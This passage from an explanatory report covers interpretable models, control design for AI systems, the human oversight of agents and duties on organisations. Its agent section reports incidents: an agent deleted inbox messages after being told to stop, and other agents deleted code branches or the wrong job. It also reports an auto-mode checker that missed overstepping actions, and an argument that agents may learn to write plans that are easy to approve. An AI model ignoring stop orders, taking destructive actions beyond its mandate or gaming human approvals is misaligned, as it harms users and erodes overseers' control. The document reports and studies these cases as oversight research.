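E[*y*] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a borrower defaults. For a yes-or-no outcome, *g* converts the probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). β₀ is a baseline, *x*ⱼ is the value of input *j*, and *f*ⱼ is the curve that turns that value into an amount to add or subtract. A person reads the model by looking at one graph per input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives an example where a straight line fails: criminal risk should fall with age and then level off.

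Some inputs matter in combination, so developers often add terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. One widely used version is the explainable boosting machine. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes how it builds each curve from many shallow decision trees. Training cycles through the inputs, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by earlier ones.

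In an additive model without pair terms, each input's contribution to the log-odds does not depend on the other inputs, so the loan officer can read the effect of changing an input straight from the graph.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The standard example of the value of reading a model comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a large mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

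The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. These patients did die less often than others, but this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

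The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of inputs. It again gave asthma patients a lower risk, as well as patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk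 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the rule system of the 1990s had found no rule about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned both patterns. Reading the rules had therefore given the earlier team an incomplete picture of the network. This supports Rudin's view that people should read the model they intend to use.

The graphs also revealed faults in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the team to discover that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered those rates as zero, meaning normal. The method's developers conducted this case study and already knew about the asthma problem, so it shows that experts can find such faults but not how often other readers would.

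### Removing a term from the model

Suppose an additive model gives a patient a 20% risk of death before it counts her asthma. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the log-odds are −1.386. If the asthma term is −0.5, the log-odds fall to −1.886, and the risk is 1 / (1 + exp(1.886)), or about 13%. A developer can remove the term by setting it to zero, or use medical knowledge to replace it:

| Asthma term | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
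|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −1.886 | 13% |
| 0, removed | −1.386 | 20% |
| +0.5, redrawn by an expert | −0.886 | 29% |

Caruana and colleagues centre every curve on zero across the training data, so that removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole. But setting the asthma term to zero only makes the model ignore asthma. The true risk for an asthma patient at home is probably higher than 20%. Because most asthma patients in the training data received intensive care, the right number cannot be estimated from that data, and someone with medical knowledge has to choose it.

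Correlated inputs can make the edit incomplete. Suppose the records also show who uses an inhaler, and that most asthma patients do. The training program might split the effect, giving −0.3 to asthma and −0.2 to inhalers. Setting the asthma term to zero would then raise the risk of a patient with both from 13% to only 17%, because the inhaler term would still lower it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, since the inhaler term might take on the whole −0.5 and return her risk to 13%. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves of correlated inputs change when developers add or remove an input and retrain. A developer who edits one term therefore has to look for other terms, including pair terms, that reflect the same pattern.

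### Whether readability costs accuracy

Many researchers have assumed that a model people can read must be less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. DARPA's call for proposals for its Explainable AI programme included a chart in which accuracy fell as explainability rose. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

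Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of hospital records, where the task was to predict which patients would return within 30 days:

| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
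| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models with pairs matched or beat the opaque methods in the table. The table omits the neural networks from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data and so may have been slightly more accurate than any of the models listed.

Credit scoring provides similar evidence. In 2018, the company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain the black box. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, had told Breiman in 2001 that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

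Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when power engineers could read the models and point out errors in the data, which the team then corrected. Benchmarks that use the same finished dataset for every method don't measure this advantage.

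Rudin and her collaborators also have a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. For many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If there are enough of these models and they differ enough, simple models can probably approximate some of them closely.

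*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) argues that noise makes it more likely that a simple model will perform nearly as well as more complex ones. For example, whether a borrower repays depends partly on later illness or unemployment, which no application form records. Complex models fit chance patterns in the training data and then do worse on new borrowers, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models. A larger share of these perform about as well as the best among them, which makes it likely that an even simpler model will do nearly as well.

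By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely but not guaranteed. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular dataset has a readable model among its good ones, and that finding it can be harder still. Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same applicant, so a refusal may depend on which model the bank happened to choose. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because it lets experts pick a model they understand.

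Recent benchmarks give mixed results, mostly because they test different kinds of readable models. Plain linear models do badly. In *TabArena* (2025), which compares methods on tables of records, the best linear model has a rating of 919, while a tuned LightGBM, a popular program for building boosted trees, has 1,532. If these ratings work like those in chess, LightGBM would beat the linear model about 97% of the time, though the ratings don't measure the margin.

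*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the gap varies. It reports macro F1 scores on seven datasets for logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. The better of the two readable methods came within 0.05 of XGBoost on five datasets and was behind by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

Rudin considers linear models and traditional decision trees too weak to represent simple models in comparisons. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and decision trees that a program has optimised as a whole. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with five opaque methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

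In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their additive model on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They also removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested the models on those regions. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. That would be useful to a bank whose new applicants differ from its past ones.

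But this additive model includes a term for every pair of inputs. With the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data, that would mean 1,035 pair terms, whereas Caruana and colleagues used ten. A version without pairs did worse on every dataset that Dimitriadis and colleagues tried. Their result shows that an additive model can be accurate, but gives little evidence of how accurate a model short enough to read would be.

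*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method with a similar limitation. The method predicts from a weighted set of known cases and came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque model on 55 datasets. The reader can see which past borrowers counted towards a prediction, but not why they were treated as similar, because an opaque neural network computes the similarity.

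For structured data, much of the apparent accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes comes from using linear models where additive ones would do better. Some gap may remain, and a bank can measure it only by testing both kinds of model on its own records. Even a gap of half a percentage point means 500 more errors in every 100,000 decisions. Rudin proposes that organisations should not deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. She also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, which would at least make any gap visible.

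### Images and language

The argument from noise does not apply well to images. The correct label for a photograph of a chair involves little chance. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she co-wrote, also makes an exception for labels that a complicated function determines without noise.

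A short list of pixels would not help a reader, because a single pixel means nothing to them. For images, Rudin's alternative is a prototype network. During training, it picks out parts of the training pictures that are typical of each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. It then labels a new picture by adding up how closely the picture's parts resemble these prototypes. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. Concept bottleneck models use a related idea, predicting named features such as wing colour before they predict the class.

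These designs make only the last steps readable. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one bird's head to another's, but not why it scored them as similar. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files has no readable model to use instead.

### When a readable model is too big to read

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that no type of model is readable in itself. A linear model with thousands of weights or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. He also observed that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with neural networks, and a weight explains little if nobody understands the input it applies to.

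Rudin's definition already allows for part of this objection, because she asks for models that are short as well as simple in form. She cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and limited decision trees to six levels of questions, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even a six-level tree can have 64 endpoints. A loan officer can follow one applicant through six questions, but an auditor checking the whole tree has to read every branch.

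Caruana and colleagues defend much larger models. Their readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, which nobody could read in full. They sort the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 are relevant. For one patient, the top six terms were all drugs, mainly for cancer and its treatment, and together they more than quadrupled her odds of returning to hospital.

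Sorting the terms helps a doctor understand one prediction, but it does not answer Lipton's objection for the model as a whole. If one of the 4,000 terms contains a pattern like the one for asthma, a doctor will notice it only when reading the list of a patient for whom it matters. Even then, a term that wrongly lowers the predicted risk will not appear among the top reasons for a high risk.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has a meaning a person can understand. Billa and colleagues classify decision trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable. A short rule list is both. The readmission model is decomposable at best, so it can support a decision about one patient, but a full audit is impractical.

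### The work of building and reading the model

To make a model readable, developers have to restrict its form, for example by limiting the number of rules or allowing only certain pairs of inputs. These limits make training harder. Billa and colleagues found that methods that aim for very compact models took significantly longer to train. The inputs also need to mean something to the reader. A loan officer can make sense of "months since last missed payment" but not "component 14", even in a short model.

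Reading a model takes time and knowledge of the subject. An accurate and transparent model can still conflict with what experts know, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* notes, and someone then has to decide which is right. The asthma rule looked wrong only to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Whether it was wrong also depended on how the model would be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose patients' treatment.

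Even readers with time and knowledge can miss a visible fault. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a simple model worked were no better at catching its mistakes than people who could not.

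## Designing controls that people can use

People can drive cars without knowing how the engine software works because the controls respond, the dashboard shows what is happening, and the brake works when something goes wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction argue that AI systems should give users the same kind of control and feedback. A loan officer who can preview a decision, limit what the model does on its own, reverse its outputs and switch it off may not need an explanation of its calculations.

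### Control without understanding

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that automation and human control are two separate scales, and he looks for designs that are high on both. Engineers had often placed them on a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees a preview, can change the settings and decides when to take the picture. Hospital pumps that let patients give themselves morphine work similarly. The patient presses a button when the pain gets worse, and the pump limits how much morphine they can have and how often.

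Shneiderman recommends that systems keep what a user is working on visible, respond quickly to each action, show progress, and let people act in small, reversible steps. Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft give more specific advice in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). They collected more than 150 recommendations, reduced them to 18 guidelines, and asked 49 designers to look for examples and violations in 20 AI products. Under the guidelines, designers should make clear how well a system performs, make its suggestions easy to dismiss or correct, and have it do less when the user's goal is unclear. Only one of the 18 is about making clear why the system did something. The designers' reviews showed that the guidelines applied to many products, but did not test whether following them gives users more control.

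Cameras are also an easy case because a photographer can see at once that a picture is blurred and take another. A wrongful loan refusal is not obvious from the decision alone, and people can undo a mistake only if they know about it. Controls over a loan model therefore depend more on other sources of information, such as the applicant's file.

### Measuring usability

The standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a stated context. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort and other resources they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far the experience of using the system meets their needs and expectations.

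If a loan officer's goal is to catch wrongful refusals, effectiveness would be the share of those refusals that the officer reverses without also approving bad loans. Efficiency would include the minutes spent on each file, and a questionnaire could measure satisfaction. The goal needs to be stated because the same screen could be highly usable for processing 80 applications a day and almost useless for finding mistakes. One of the three measures can improve while another gets worse, and satisfaction is by far the easiest to measure.

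### Feeling in control and being in control

Even a little control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how students had ranked on a standardised test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones, because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were.

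The size of the adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, about 70% chose the model whether they could move its forecasts by 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, compared with 47% of those who could not move them at all. Moving a forecast by two percentiles does little to correct a model that typically misses by 17.5, but people seemed to want some say in the result, even a little. Allowing small adjustments helps an organisation whose model forecasts better than its staff, though it could also help one that wants staff to accept a poor model.

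People can like having controls even when the controls don't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves. It is hard to tell whether a feed contains the right posts, so people may not notice when a setting is broken.

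Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Almost 23,000 YouTube users installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the user's group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that its buttons are not meant to block whole topics, so part of the problem was a mismatch between what the buttons did and what users thought they were for.

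One of the buttons did better in a later test. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average, but nothing had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. The accounts were far more persistent than most people would be. In a survey for the same paper, 44% of US users did not know the button existed.

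The options have also changed. Since August 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. In the same month, YouTube began to leave the home page empty for people who had turned off their watch history and had little earlier history. In late 2025 it started testing a feed that users can adjust by typing what they want to see. Typing a request is easier than training a recommender one click at a time, but users still need to know whether the request changed anything. They cannot easily run Mozilla's comparison themselves, because they never see the feed they would have had without using the controls.

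People may also prefer one kind of explanation but perform better with another. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, showed 231 people online a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. Participants predicted the car's next moves in four short clips, first without an explanation and then with one. Each person received the car's rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, plain text, text in simpler language, or program code. People rated the simpler text more useful than the tree, but those with the tree predicted more moves correctly.

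Among participants with little experience of computer science, the simpler text compared more favourably with the tree than it did among other participants. This was on the main prediction score, which also accounted for confidence. One format would therefore not suit everyone, and asking users which they prefer would not reliably identify the one that helps them most. Participants watched a simulation for about 20 minutes and had nothing at stake if they misjudged the car.

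### Verification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues would stop trying to explain opaque models to their users. As part of their alternative, qualified experts would verify a system by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify it. They distinguish between trust, a feeling of confidence that can come from familiarity, and reliance, which is based on consistent performance that people can check. For example, a bank's credit experts could test a model on past loans and certify it for a particular type of borrower. The loan officer would then rely on the certificate as a patient relies on a medicine's approval.

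Another part of their proposal is "User-Sensible AI", which means systems fitted to a particular community of users, with experts acting as intermediaries. They also cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. It found that interactive adaptation, where the system and the user adjust to each other, helped people most in making sense of an AI but was the least used approach. The remaining parts of the proposal are technical analysis of models for specialists and stronger scientific foundations for AI research.

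This would relieve loan officers of a task many of them do badly. But certification describes how a model performs across many cases, and the officer has to decide about one. A model could pass every test and still reject an applicant because her file lists a debt she has already paid off. Someone has to recognise that the experts' tests didn't cover her case.

Others reply that people cannot direct a system they don't understand. The Boeing 737 MAX is a severe example. Its flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots had controls in the cockpit, but these were not enough to prevent two crashes that killed 346 people. Pilots needed to know that the software existed, how it behaved when a sensor failed and how to switch it off, though they did not need to read its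 code.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that users need a working mental model, a rough idea of what a system does and where it fails, so that they know which tasks to give it. Users can build this model by trying the system and watching it succeed and fail, especially near the limits of its competence. Mueller and colleagues also report that users often don't need explanations until something surprises them. In one study of a simulated diagnosis system, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, such as when the system made errors or changed its diagnosis.

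The two positions overlap because verification could produce the information about the model's limits that users need, if the experts pass it on in a form that fits the work. A certificate marked only "approved" would not help the officer, but a note that the model often errs when debt records are over three months old would show them which files to check.

### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in many steps, with access to tools such as email, files or payments. A bank's agent might collect an applicant's documents, update her file, run the risk model and send her the decision. The officer then has to control these actions as well as the decision, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

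For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents to write software. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. Earlier research concentrated on watching and reviewing, so it missed much of the control people exercise in advance. The developers also took shortcuts, such as assuming code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Most of the 17 were heavy users of agents, so people with less experience would probably find oversight harder.

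*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists controls for agents that operate a computer. A plan preview shows the agent's intended steps before it takes any important action. Step confirmation requires the user's permission when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Users can also interrupt the agent, pause it or take over. Each control helps with a different kind of mistake. A preview can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, but not that it will later pick the wrong file.

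A stop control has to work even if the model ignores it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An instruction typed into a conversation works only if the model follows it, so a more dependable stop would cut off the agent's access to the mailbox from outside.

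Undo is also harder to provide for agents than for a word processor. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files within a project without a safety check in some settings, because developers' version-control software keeps the earlier versions. Nothing similar exists for a payment or for a letter that an applicant has already read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes examples from the company's own incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. In another, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

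*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. A bank could let its agent gather documents freely but require an officer to approve every refusal letter. It could also hold each letter for an hour before sending it, so that the refusal could still be reversed during that time.

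### How often people approve, interrupt and catch errors

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Most requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may find a whole plan easier to judge than an isolated command, although rejecting a plan can also be a way to ask for a revision.

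Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request on screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue, where people gradually stop reading what they approve.

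The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, a safeguard is weak if it depends on someone reading the fifty-first request as carefully as the first.

Anthropic uses these results to support "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.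 In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

Experienced users had already been moving away from approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed.

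To step in at the right moment, users need to follow what the agent is doing. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip or give up on reading the reasoning an agent displays because it takes too much time or contains too much information. One said following it closely would turn them from a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Rules set in advance

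If people tire of answering requests, they could set rules beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated check passed to them, which included all seven that overstepped. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

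| Design | Overstepping actions blocked | Requests per person | Overstepping requests that people approved | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automated check first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead were approved automatically by an "allow" rule. Yet all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. This resembles the result with placebo settings, except that here the controls worked and the users' choices let the actions through.

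Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overstepping because the user had not asked for it, but many people would welcome such a call, and everyone in the rules group who received that request approved it. Reading private messages is harder to defend, but 17 of the 23 people in that group who received the request approved it. The comparison with the automated check is also imperfect, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group and the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. No real money or messages were at stake.

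A firm "never" rule would have been more protective, but it needs software that can recognise the forbidden action. Yan also built a program that sorts agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In simulations of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten ambiguous tools, five received different action labels on different runs. A rule that relies on these labels could therefore work one day and fail the next, which would prevent users from learning what it does.

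### What oversight does to the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. A user has to pursue their own goal while tracking the agent's plan, judging each step as an expert would and foreseeing its consequences. Agents produce information faster than anyone can review it, so people resort to shortcuts such as trusting a fluent summary. The agent also does the work that used to keep users' skills in practice. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in an emergency, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

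Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users' approvals could also harm the agent's training. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for developers and employers. Developers could group related actions into one review, reserve requests for decisions that need human judgement, and add prompts that make people think before deciding. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the task without AI, and make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. This would measure attention directly, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

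Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a person must authorise an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a search engine returns results for the person to evaluate. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because reading them takes attention that oversight has already used up.

Their position paper presents no new data, and it combines two claims that need different evidence. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people become less watchful during a long session. The claim that they lose skills over months or years rests largely on research into other kinds of automation, along with short studies and users' own reports. Breaks would help with tiredness but would not restore lost expertise.

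Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed real overseers for longer than most studies have. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor gave written feedback on at least five conversations a week, alongside their usual teaching. The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but one called the reviewing "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They found it repetitive and did not know whether it had any effect.

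For most of the term, the tutors' feedback had no effect on the assistant because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality first. The researchers used the feedback once, in week nine, to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. They also changed the tutors' interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page for sharing interesting cases gave them a sense of community. Questionnaire scores for mastery, which covers how well people understand their role and its effects, rose for seven of the eight tutors. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and they had the new interface for only about three weeks.

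People with placebo settings were content, but these tutors were not. The tutors were spending hours on the work and looking for results, which may be why they noticed there were none. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for feedback that has no effect.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One realised they had treated opposite things as problems in different conversations. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer. Similarly, a bank officer cannot override refusals consistently if nobody has settled how much risk the bank will accept.

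### A system that responds and a user who pays attention

Usable AI places fewer requirements on a model's internal workings than the other technical routes do, but more on its behaviour. The system has to be steerable, so that a setting or instruction changes what it does, and predictable enough for people to learn what each control will do. As many of its actions as possible should also be reversible. An opaque model can meet all three conditions. Readability doesn't guarantee them, because a readable model's outputs may still take effect before anyone sees them.

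Users have to keep paying attention, sometimes for hours when nothing goes wrong. Designers can reduce this burden by asking for fewer, more important decisions and by making the effects of each one visible. Managers decide whether the officer has time to use the controls. If the bank expects a decision every four minutes, the officer will rarely use even a well-designed override button.

The same principles apply to the appeal process, which is the applicant's only control. She needs to see the status of her case, correct the record of her debt without starting again, and find out whether the correction changed the decision.

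## Putting the duty on organisations: responsible and trustworthy AI

An appeal form is useful to a loan applicant only if someone at the bank has to act on it. Advocates of responsible and trustworthy AI therefore argue that an organisation that uses a model owes it to the people affected to test, document and supervise the model and correct its mistakes, whether or not a loan officer or an applicant notices a problem.

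### Why users cannot do this alone

The loan officer has a few minutes for each file, and the applicant probably has no training in statistics. Neither can make the bank retrain the model. Many faults are also invisible in a single case. Suppose a faulty data feed leaves a paid-off debt on one file in 1,000. An officer who handles 80 applications a day would see an affected file about once every two and a half working weeks, and would have little reason to connect it with the previous one. A bank that receives 100,000 applications a year would have about 100 with the error, and could find them by checking its records against those of other lenders.

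The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see how a company scores them cannot detect errors or discrimination, so the company escapes scrutiny. BEUC expects enforceable duties to discourage companies from using unfair criteria that would otherwise stay hidden.

Airline passengers rely on the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator to check that the aircraft is safe. The 737 MAX crashes show that this arrangement can fail. Duties on organisations need someone outside the organisation who can enforce them. Individuals are still needed because they may notice errors that the organisation misses. The bank's tests might not detect that the applicant has paid a debt still on her record, but she knows she has, so the bank must also give her a way to correct it.

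### Conduct and properties

Responsible AI concerns an organisation's conduct, which an outsider can judge from records such as test reports, staff training and the results of appeals. Testing a system is the only way to establish whether it has the properties of trustworthy AI. A careless organisation can have a good model by luck. For example, a small lender might buy an accurate and fair model without testing it, and offer applicants no appeal. Its decisions would be sound until borrowers' circumstances changed, and then nobody would notice that the model had become unreliable.

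The best-known lists of requirements mix the two. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It set out seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system and intervene in its work.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and has a fallback if something goes wrong.
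3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and checks its quality.
4. Transparency: people can trace decisions, get explanations and know that they are dealing with an AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to different users.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider effects on society and the environment.
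7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The US standards institute NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. According to the framework, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework also describes four functions for organisations, called govern, map, measure and manage. The two documents put the main forms of user control in different places:

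| | EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Half of a characteristic, "explainable and interpretable" |
| Interpretability | A question in the checklist for developers | The other half of the same characteristic |
| Human oversight | Part of the first requirement | Mainly a task for the organisation, under "govern" and "map" |
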